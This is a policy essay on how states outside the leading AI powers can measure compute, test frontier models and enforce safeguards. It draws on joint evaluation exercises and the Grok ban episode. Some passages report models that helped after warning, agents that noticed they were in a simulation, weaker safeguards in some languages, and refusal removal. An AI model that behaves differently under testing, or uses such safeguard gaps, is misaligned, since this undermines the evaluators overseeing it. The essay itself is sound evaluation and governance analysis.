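A country that hosts data centres gains the means to inspect computing, which it lacked when all the computing was abroad. It grants planning permission, connects the electricity and can make tax breaks conditional, as Brazil did. Its officials can also enter the building and demand invoices.

Those invoices would reveal a good deal. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Even without seeing any code, an official could multiply the number of chips by their speed, a realistic utilisation of 40% and the rental time:

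10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the official would know to ask whether the customer was training a model or serving users with an existing one. The calculation would not show what the model could do. A customer could also keep each rental small by splitting the work between countries, though the work would then take longer.

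Malaysia hosts chips but is far from using the power they could give it. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on 1 December, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). He asked Washington for a list of the importers so that his ministry could start its own register and check whether they ship the chips elsewhere. India's government knows more about part of its computing capacity, because start-ups and researchers must apply to use the tens of thousands of chips whose rental it subsidises. The Gulf companies report under American licences, so some of the most useful information about Emirati and Saudi data centres goes to Washington.

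None of the host measures described here requires a data centre to report large training runs or check what its cloud customers do. Malaysia's directive covers moving chips across borders, and Redata's conditions were economic and environmental. The AI laws of Kazakhstan and Vietnam regulate systems and the people who develop or use them, not the renting of chips. A US proposal in January 2024 came closest. It would have made American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models, but the Biden administration left office without putting it into force.

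Malaysia's planned register could become the first such check in an outside state if the ministry recorded large rentals as well as imports. Operators already keep this information for billing, so collecting it would cost little. Politics is the harder problem, because Anwar has promised not to single out Chinese investors. The duty would therefore have to cover Google's customers as well, and the American companies whose investment he wants might object to identifying their customers to Malaysian officials.

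## Who tests frontier models, and by whose standards

An official in Johor could estimate from rental invoices how much computation went into a model, but finding out what the model can do requires testing it. American and British government institutes have tested frontier models before release. None of the outside states is known to have done so, although Kenya has written test tasks and India has asked Washington for early access to a restricted model.

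### What testers need

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could break into a hospital's computers. Its testers build a copy of a typical hospital network, hide a file on one machine, give the model a hacker's tools and tell it to find the file. They repeat the test, because a model that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. They also vary the instructions and tools, a step called elicitation, because a poor result may only mean that the instructions or tools were poor. Then they read the records of each attempt and decide whether the model is dangerous.

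Testers need more access to a frontier model than an ordinary customer account gives them. A released model may refuse to attack a hospital even though it could, so testers need a version without such refusals to measure its ability, and the normal version to measure its safeguards. If they want to influence the release, they need both versions before launch, and only the developer can provide them.

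Testing also takes skilled people. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise on AI agents in which testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. That produced 2,808 records for people to check, many in languages that few safety researchers speak.

The computing cost of testing a model varies greatly. A simple test of a small open-weight model can run on a good home computer in two hours, but hacking tests on a frontier model may need hours of the model's time for each attempt. Control over the computing also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and rated only two as highly independent. Both controlled their own computing, one through a grant and the other through university hardware and paid cloud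 services. Several others relied on free credits from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which could decline to renew them.

Testers must also be free to publish unfavourable findings. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking frontier companies to let several outside organisations work inside them. The signatories want evaluators to control their own reports. They do not want companies to own the reports or make payment depend on the findings.

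Finally, everyone has to agree on what counts as failure. In the exercise on agents, a model asked to commit fraud passed only if it refused outright. A model given a harmless task could fail by leaking private data, but also by refusing the task or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in execution failures. A regulator who counted every failed task as dangerous behaviour would therefore include cases where the model was only incompetent.

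### The international testing network

Government institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only middle-income member. India is not a member, although the network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

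According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after talks in San Diego in December 2025, dropping the word "safety". Britain became coordinator. The network develops evaluation methods but cannot order a developer to do anything. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its results.

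The network had published three joint exercises by October 2026. In the late-2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and a knowledge test in 14 languages, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The testers knew that models had largely mastered some of these tests, but their main aim was to learn how to run the same test in different places.

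The next exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated a set of 699 English prompts, in full or in part, into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of the languages checked its judgments.

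The automated judge often missed one kind of bad answer, in which a model warned the user that something was illegal and then helped anyway. The judge disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at almost 19%, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training data.

The July 2025 agent exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. For fraud and leaks, the testers gave the models imitation tools, such as a fake payment service, so that harmful actions would hurt nobody. The agents passed less often than the chat models had five months earlier, though the tasks and models were different. A few detected that they were in a simulation, which makes a test less reliable because a model might act differently in real use.

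With 156 tasks, small differences between languages mean little. If a model passes 40% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues also ran each combination of model and language only once, and they rightly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

None of the three exercises tested whether models could help with biological weapons, and the models named in the first two were already public. The network has made its members better at testing, but these exercises did not give them a say in whether a model was released.

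### Kenya's part, and India's absence

Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise and wrote the analysis of them. For the agent exercise, they wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the tools for those tasks. France's institute was the only other one outside the leading AI powers to contribute new tasks.

Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in either exercise. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. South Korea, by contrast, could rerun the agent tests with models of different sizes, and found that larger ones generally passed more often. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing. If its staff doubted a Kiswahili result, they might have had to ask Singapore to repeat the test.

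Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained influence over the content of tests but not the means to run them. The record is consistent with that, but poverty may not be the reason, since Canada could certainly afford model runs and has no documented ones either. Both countries may have chosen to concentrate on languages, though published reports can't show whether they did.

The absence of an Indian institute is odder, because the agent exercise included Hindi and Telugu, which hundreds of millions of Indians speak. Automated scores differed from human judgments most often in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The people best placed to spot mistakes in Hindi and Telugu had no institutional role in designing the scoring.

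### Safeguards in less-used languages

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safeguards are somewhat weaker outside English, but the size of the gap depends on the model and the type of risk. Vij and colleagues found a modest gap overall, including in widely spoken languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. Safeguards against attempts to trick the model were generally the weakest. But English did worse than several other languages on privacy, so switching from English does not always make a model less safe. In the agent exercise, English had only a slight advantage overall, with no consistent pattern in the underlying results.

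Singapore tested models by asking people in nine Asia-Pacific countries to provoke biased answers. The testers succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, according to Adams and colleagues' *Global Index on Responsible AI*. This result concerns stereotypes and provides little evidence about whether models would help with weapons.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a sharper contrast. A small Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave unsafe answers to roughly a tenth of the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model dates from 2024 and is far from the frontier. Software translated the requests, and a very small model judged the answers, a kind of judging that proved unreliable in the joint exercises. The test shows that such a gap can exist, but it is a poor basis for estimating the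 gap's size in the best models of late 2026.

Even a modest gap in safeguards between languages matters to a ministry in Nairobi if the developer has tested them mainly in English. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a February 2026 consensus that recommends considering different languages and cultures but does not oblige developers to do so.

### Three ways to organise testing

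India, Singapore and Russia have each designed a different role for the state in testing AI.

| | India's AI Safety Institute | Singapore's AI Verify and Moonshot | Russia's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Research, draft standards, benchmarks and test methods | AI Verify: principles such as fairness and robustness. Moonshot: language models' answers and resistance to attack | Security of "trusted" models; possible illegal uses of AI systems |
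| Who sees the results | Regulators and industry receive technical guidance | The company or agency that runs the test, unless it publishes them | Federal security bodies for trusted models; operators for their own tests |
| What follows from failure | No automatic consequence | No automatic consequence | No trusted status, and so no use in state systems or critical infrastructure |

India's institute has a broad mandate but does not appear to have published a test of a frontier model. The government's summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommends giving it "adequate resources". *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an October 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, treats a proper institute as something the country still needs. In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complains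 that India lacks benchmarks of its own. The institute could start by developing these, since the work would depend more on Indian languages and examples than on non-public access to a model.

Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary toolkit that companies run on their own systems. It combines software tests with questions about how a company manages its AI, and sets no general pass mark. Singapore used Moonshot, an open-source companion toolkit for language models, to run the network's multilingual and agent tests, and released the multilingual prompts. Officials in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur could download the toolkit and prompts and test any model they can access, without first building a laboratory.

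Singapore's approach is the easiest for its neighbours to adopt because anyone can download the test prompts in its toolkit. But developers can download them too, and a model trained on them may do well on the test and still behave badly when a user asks something new. A government that adopted the toolkit would need some private questions of its own.

Russia's abandoned draft was the only one of the three that penalized failure. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* reports that the agencies responsible for information security and countering technical intelligence would have checked trusted models, while operators would have tested their own systems for possible illegal uses. Security agencies have inspectors and legal powers that India's institute lacks. But their usual job is to protect state secrets, so they would probably have focused more on leaks and hidden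 code than on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. They also have little reason to publish their findings, so private companies and foreign researchers could not have learned from them.

### Who gets a model early

American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and American developers now give the US government early access under the June 2026 framework. China, a middle-income country, requires security assessments before public chatbots launch. No other middle-income government is documented to have tested a frontier model before release. As far as the public record shows, Kenya has not gained pre-release access through its network membership.

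Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave to no foreign government, made the difference more visible. In early July, IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) quoted a senior Indian official as saying that India was negotiating with the United States for a place in Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. It is unclear whether India got a place, and no middle-income government is known to have received early access to Mythos.

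Even if India had gained access through Glasswing, its role would have differed from the British institute's. Indian engineers could have used the model to test their payment systems and power grids, and would have learned a good deal about its hacking ability. But they would not necessarily have received a version without safeguards, the right to publish their findings or any influence over a wider release. India was negotiating with Washington over a private company's product, which suggests that a future request for testing access might need American approval too.

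Pressure for independent testing and binding oversight of frontier systems is growing in India. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described a renewed debate over both after several incidents involving AI agents.

### Common tests or local ones

Supporters of common international tests want a result from one country to be usable in another. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model if one gives it more time or better tools. The network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026, therefore covers how to choose benchmarks, set up the model, draw out its abilities, score its answers and keep records. If a British team followed such rules, a Peruvian regulator could understand its result without repeating the work. With common tests, developers would also not have to send unreleased models to dozens of governments, where they might be stolen.

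Critics reply that whoever writes the test decides which harms count. Okolo and Raji make a similar complaint about AI rules in general. Adan and colleagues cite Kenyan researchers who examined HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and found that it neglected tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. A model could score well and still give poor advice in a clinic that mostly treats malaria.

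The network's own tests had similar problems, and not only for poor countries. One Telugu prompt in the multilingual exercise asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone named Mika, because the original came from a Japanese dataset. Another was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canadian reviewers pointed out that it had expired in Canada. The models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, where these can seem rude, so a scorer looking for a plain "no" could mark a polite refusal as a failure.

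Members also have national interests in these choices. In February 2026, NIST (2026), the American agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. It also promised to promote rigorous measurement. The two aims may often coincide, but when they don't, a country outside the network has no representative there to object.

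The case for common tests is strongest for dangerous technical abilities. A flaw in widely used server software is the same in Nairobi as in London, so both governments can use the same test of whether a model can exploit it. Fraud depends much more on local habits, such as how people send money and which officials they trust, and Kenya's tasks added most here. Safeguards fall between the two. Everyone can agree that a model should not explain how to spread a pathogen, but only a Kiswahili speaker can check whether it refuses in Kiswahili.

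Common tests could also come from a wider group of institutes. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise lead the work on at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and get direct access to the models under written, multi-year terms. Participants could publish separately and keep the tools they helped to build. This would address much of the criticism, but testing would be somewhat slower and less consistent because ten participants would have to agree on methods that two or three now settle.

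Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive details of tests for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. This is sensible because a detailed biological test could help an attacker, and a published one could end up in a model's training data. But for the risks with the highest stakes, a government outside the group would then have to accept results it could neither repeat nor fully examine.

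## Where safeguards against catastrophic risk could be enforced

Finding a dangerous capability helps only if a government can then make someone act on it. Of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU's AI Office has that power. Other governments would have to use whatever authority they already have over the AI company, its servers, its customers or its users.

Suppose an American company trains a model in the United States, runs it on servers there and in Johor, Malaysia, and sells access in Brazil and Vietnam. Two months after launch, testers discover that it can break into hospital networks and shut them down without human help. Nobody is known to have used it this way. Six months later a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, and people in Iran download it.

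| Where a state can act | Catastrophic risks within reach | Power needed | Outside states with that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | All, including accidents during testing and theft of the model | Orders to test, withhold or withdraw a model | Russia over its own developers; none over American or Chinese ones |
| Training site | Dangerous training runs; theft | Reports on large runs; inspection; orders to stop | Hosts such as Malaysia and India could legislate, but have no such rule |
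| Data centre running the model | Theft; an AI agent out of control on those servers | Access to records; disconnection | Hosts, through general powers |
| Market | Misuse by local customers; other risks only through bargaining | Blocking, fines, removal from app stores | Most, if they can block websites or fine a local branch |
| Firms and agencies using the model | Failures of, and attacks on, essential services | Licences and purchasing rules | All, over their own banks, hospitals and ministries |
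| People who download open weights | Misuse by people the police can find | Criminal law | All at home; none abroad |

### Headquarters and the training site

The US government has the most power in this example because the developer's managers, engineers and servers are mostly on its territory. But few American laws cover this situation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York. A capability that testers found before anyone misused it would not normally count as an incident.

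CSIS describes a stronger California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes that requirement.

Washington could act faster with an export order like the one it used against Mythos and Fable in June. Such an order would cut off customers in Brazil and Vietnam, but an American criminal could legally keep using the model. The order would also stop Brazilian engineers from using the model to find weaknesses in their hospitals before an attacker did.

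An outside state cannot give orders at a developer's headquarters, but it can send evidence to a government with more influence. Schwab and colleagues discuss a proposal by Iradukunda for countries to record serious incidents under the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice and share the records with the AI Office. Users in Brazil, for example, would probably get a safer model if the office made the developer retrain it, but they might not if the office only ordered a filter for European users. Iradukunda also warns that the better-resourced partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda.

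A government with power over the training site could act before the model was finished, when researchers may lose control of an agent they are testing or thieves may copy a model that has no safeguards yet. In the example, the company trained the model in the United States, so Malaysia had nothing to inspect. If the company had trained it in Johor, Malaysian officials could have asked for the rental invoices, but no Malaysian law would have required anyone to report the training run. SB 1047 is a precedent for such a law, because it would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power.

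### The data centre in Johor

Malaysia could send officials into the data centre, demand customer records or cut off its electricity. Its rules on chips and online content do not cover dangerous capabilities, so it would probably have to rely on general criminal or emergency powers. The developer could then move the work to its American servers. If it had spare capacity there, hospitals in Brazil would be no safer, and customers might notice only slower replies.

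A host country has more influence when the danger is on its own territory. If an AI agent running in a data centre in Johor began attacking other computers and its operators could not stop it, disconnecting the data centre would stop that copy. The Malaysian authorities could also make the data centre guard better against theft of the model, since the servers that run it hold its parameters.

Malaysia could also order the company to preserve its logs, which might show whether a customer had already tried to attack a hospital. But the data centre's operator may not be able to read them if the developer encrypts its data. Malaysia would then need the developer's cooperation or help from American investigators.

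### What market bans have achieved

The blocking of Grok in January 2026 is the best evidence of what outside states can get by closing their markets. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, according to TechNode Global (2026). Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported that Indonesian officials had found no effective safeguards to stop users making pornography from photographs of Indonesian residents.

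The Philippines announced its own ban on Grok on 15 January, treating the "undressing" feature as a cybercrime. All three governments relied on existing laws, according to the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*. They also had experience restricting online services over pornography, gambling and illegal sales.

On 14 January, four days after the first block of Grok, X announced worldwide limits on editing photographs of real people. xAI then promised the Philippines a local version of Grok without the features used for deepfakes, according to NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* (2026). Malaysia restored access on 23 January, two days after meeting X's representatives, as Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* records. Indonesia followed on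 1 February after X described its measures in a letter, according to China Daily's *Indonesia permits Elon Musk's Grok to resume service after ban* (2026).

Brazil left Grok available and demanded proof that the safeguards worked. Inspectors at its data protection authority, the ANPD, had repeatedly tested the platform, according to an ANPD document. On 20 January the authority, federal prosecutors and the national consumer office jointly recommended changes. Tech Policy Press' *X tried to sidestep Brazil's inquiry on AI deepfakes* describes how X's Brazilian branch tried to deflect responsibility. It also quotes Idec, a consumer group that compared the recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire" and wanted tougher action.

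The agencies issued orders on 11 February. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* records their findings that X had supplied no evidence that its measures worked and that preliminary tests still produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. X had to fix every version of Grok and document the results within five business days, or risk fines. Prosecutors also required monthly reports.

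Malaysia and Indonesia had already restored access by then. Grok may have behaved differently in each country, but the Brazilian tests are a good reason not to rely on a company's letter when deciding whether to lift a ban. The dates also don't prove that the bans caused the worldwide change. Britain and France were pressing X too, according to Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*.

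South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, which led the company to revise its privacy terms before the app returned in April. The suspension did not affect DeepSeek's open-weight models, which Koreans could still download and run themselves.

Fines work best against a company with staff or money in the country. In February 2025 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge fined X's local branch R$8.1 million (about $1.4 million) for disobeying court orders to identify an account holder, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Federal Court justice fines X $1.4M for non-compliance* (2025). The court had blocked X for more than a month in 2024, until the company paid earlier fines and named a legal representative. Both cases concerned a social network, but a court could also fine or block an AI developer with a Brazilian branch.

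### What Brazil and Vietnam could order

In the example, Brazil's problem is finding a legal ground for blocking the model. Sexualised images of real people violate privacy and consumer law as soon as a model produces them, but a model's ability to attack hospitals may violate neither until someone uses it. A judge might still order a block to prevent serious harm, but the developer would contest it. Brazil's AI bill, which has not passed, would let regulators suspend the system and require the developer to document any serious risks it could not remove.

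Brazil is also gaining some authority over app stores. The ANPD has begun checking how ready AI applications and app stores are for new obligations under Decree 12.976 of 2026. App stores are useful to a regulator because it can ask Apple and Google to remove a product even if the developer has no office in Brazil. But removing an app does not affect business customers who connect to the model directly.

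Vietnam's AI law lets officials suspend a system if its provider has misclassified it, and requires developers to help suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Neither provision would apply if a provider classified its system truthfully and a test showed the system was dangerous before any serious incident occurred. Vietnam can still block foreign services under other laws, as it did in May 2025, when the technology ministry ordered telecoms companies to block Telegram.

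A block in both countries would make the model only somewhat harder for local criminals to use. Grok remained reachable in Indonesia and Malaysia through simple workarounds, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026). An attacker in a third country would not need a workaround and could attack a hospital in Hanoi as easily as before.

Exclusion is therefore more useful for bargaining than for protection. The threat of losing customers might persuade the developer to filter hacking requests or check who its users are. But this would be a harder bargain than the one over Grok, because programmers and security staff use the skills that make a model good at hacking, and the developer could lose customers worldwide by limiting those skills. Brazil and Vietnam would have a better chance if they made the demand together and agreed on a test to decide when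 the model could return.

### Supervisors of banks, hospitals and ministries

Every state outside the leading AI powers can regulate how its banks use AI without passing an AI law, because it already licenses them. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note for this purpose, which applies to all the financial institutions it licenses (CBUAE, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* dates the note to 11 February 2026.

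Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026) explains that the central bank's guidance note is not legally binding, but supervisors will probably consider it in their assessments. The central bank expects institutions to examine their AI suppliers, obtain audit rights by contract, commission independent cybersecurity assessments, prepare fallbacks, and keep the ability to suspend or terminate a system. An institution that ignores the guidance risks losing its licence to operate.

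Suppose a bank in Abu Dhabi also uses the American model. Once the model's hacking ability was known, the central bank could press the bank to disconnect the model from its payment systems, and a bank that had followed the guidance could do so quickly. If all licensed banks insisted on audit rights, the developer would have to grant them or lose the banks' business. But a bank would mainly want to know whether its data and services were secure and have little reason to test whether the model could attack hospitals.

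The UAE's central bank could not order an AI developer to retrain its model. A 2025 law did extend the bank's authority to technology that enables financial services, even if the supplier isn't a bank, and raised the maximum fine to AED 1 billion (about $272 million), according to White & Case's *UAE enacts the New CBUAE Law*. Pinsent Masons' *CBUAE updates guidance for technology firms after regulation shift* (2026) reports that the central bank has since clarified that the relevant article creates no new categories of financial activity. A company running a payment system might need a licence, but a developer whose general-purpose model is used by a bank probably would not.

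Schwab and colleagues found the same limit in other sectors. Only four of the 97 sector-specific provisions they identified treat a provider's own general-purpose model as the thing to evaluate, and none is enforceable. Reporting duties are limited too, because they usually begin with an event that a supervisor already recognises, such as fraud or a service outage. Discovering that a model can attack hospitals would not trigger them.

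Supervisors can still reduce the damage from an attack. Health authorities in Brazil and Vietnam could order hospitals to fix vulnerable software, isolate old equipment and practise working without computers. These measures would help whichever model an attacker used. Ministries could also set conditions when they buy AI. Japan's government purchasing guidelines require a check before a system goes into service and another after a major update to its model. Kenya or Peru could adopt the same rule without a new AI law.

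### The open-weight rival in Iran

A company that releases open weights loses most of its control over the model. In the example, the American developer could close a customer's account, but the Chinese developer could not delete the model from a computer in Tehran. A website hosting the model could delete its copy, but anyone who had already downloaded it could share it again.

Running the model would not require a large data centre. If it has 500 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, they take up 500 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, which leaves some room for computation. Iranian users could also choose a smaller version that runs on cheaper hardware.

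Iran's police could arrest a criminal who used the model, and its government could ban ministries and universities from running it. Neither power would help a Brazilian hospital if the attackers worked for the Iranian state. Brazil could investigate an attack and charge the suspects, but would have little chance of bringing them to trial. Malaysia's control over the data centre in Johor would no longer matter, because the Iranian copy doesn't run there.

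China could have done the most, before the developer published the model. Its authorities could have required a test for hacking ability and stopped the release, though this would have gone beyond their usual content review.

Restrictions on the American model would therefore give defenders about six months in this example. Hospitals could use that time to repair their systems, ideally with access to the model that had exposed the weaknesses. Cutting off every foreign customer at once would slow attackers but waste some of that time, because defenders would lose access too. An order that let approved security teams keep access would make better use of the delay.

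### Would developers move to states with weak rules?

Frontier developers would find it difficult to move to countries with weaker AI rules, and moving would often achieve little. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Dubai would still have to comply with EU rules or give up its European customers. This weakens opponents' frequent warning that strict rules will drive developers abroad.

It would also need enough computing power. By the calculation used earlier for rented chips, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the Californian threshold, would need

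10^27 ÷ (3 × 10^25) × 10,000 ≈ 330,000 chips.

The chips would use about 460 megawatts, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. That is between a quarter and two-fifths of Russia's data-centre capacity. Russia also cannot legally buy the chips.

The Emirates are a more realistic destination because they have money, electricity and few binding AI rules. But the 35,000 newer chips that the US approved for G42 in 2025 equal only about 90,000 H100s for this kind of work, so the same run would take most of a year. More chips would require more American licences. In Malaysia or Brazil, a developer that gave up its American headquarters could also lose its exclusion from the new licensing rule. A company that moved to avoid American regulation could therefore become more dependent on American officials.

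Staff are harder to move than servers, because frontier developers recruit heavily around San Francisco, London and a few Chinese cities, where experienced researchers can change employers without moving their families. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their headquarters in California since the state passed SB 53. This is only weak evidence that they would stay under much stricter laws, because SB 53 requires little that they were not already doing. American developers also have little reason to move to a more permissive country while the United States has no federal law requiring safety tests.

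Moving computing work to another country is much easier than moving a company, as Chinese companies showed by renting chips in Southeast Asia. If Malaysia alone made data centres report large training runs, a customer who wanted secrecy could rent in Thailand. Countries that host data centres would therefore do better to adopt such a rule together, or to persuade the US government to include it in chip export licences.

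Open-weight developers and people who modify existing models can also move to another country more easily. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than training it, so someone could do it in almost any country. Strict rules for companies headquartered in the United States would not stop this, and neither would keeping advanced chips out of most states outside the leading AI powers.

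### Could Russia or Iran be bound by an agreement?

A government under sanctions can still accept limits. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran restricted its uranium enrichment and admitted international inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The case shows that a sanctioned state can keep an agreement but needs a reason to continue. New penalties do less to deter a government that has already lost access to Western banks and chips.

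An AI agreement would have to offer Russia or Iran something without increasing the danger. Large supplies of chips would be an attractive reward, but they would allow bigger training runs. Medical software, help defending hospitals against attacks, or supervised access to computing power would be safer, though sanctions law might need exceptions for them.

Inspectors could check for large training runs more easily than for misuse. A site drawing 460 megawatts needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Inspectors could count the chips there and check whether their electricity use matches the declared work. Schwab and colleagues also cite research on hardware and cryptographic methods that could verify how much computation went into training without exposing the model's parameters. Moscow would want that protection so that foreign inspectors could not copy a Russian model.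 But developers would need trustworthy measuring equipment on every important chip, including those that reached Russia through intermediaries.

None of these methods would reliably find the single server running the open-weight model in Iran. The server might use 10 kilowatts, about as much as five electric kettles, and could sit in an ordinary office. A treaty could forbid the Iranian government from using the model to attack hospitals, but inspectors would probably learn of a breach only after an attack, and only if investigators could trace it.

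The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining in 1975. An AI agreement with Russia or Iran would be more credible if it covered large training sites, which inspectors can count, and the publication of new open-weight models, which other countries can download and test.
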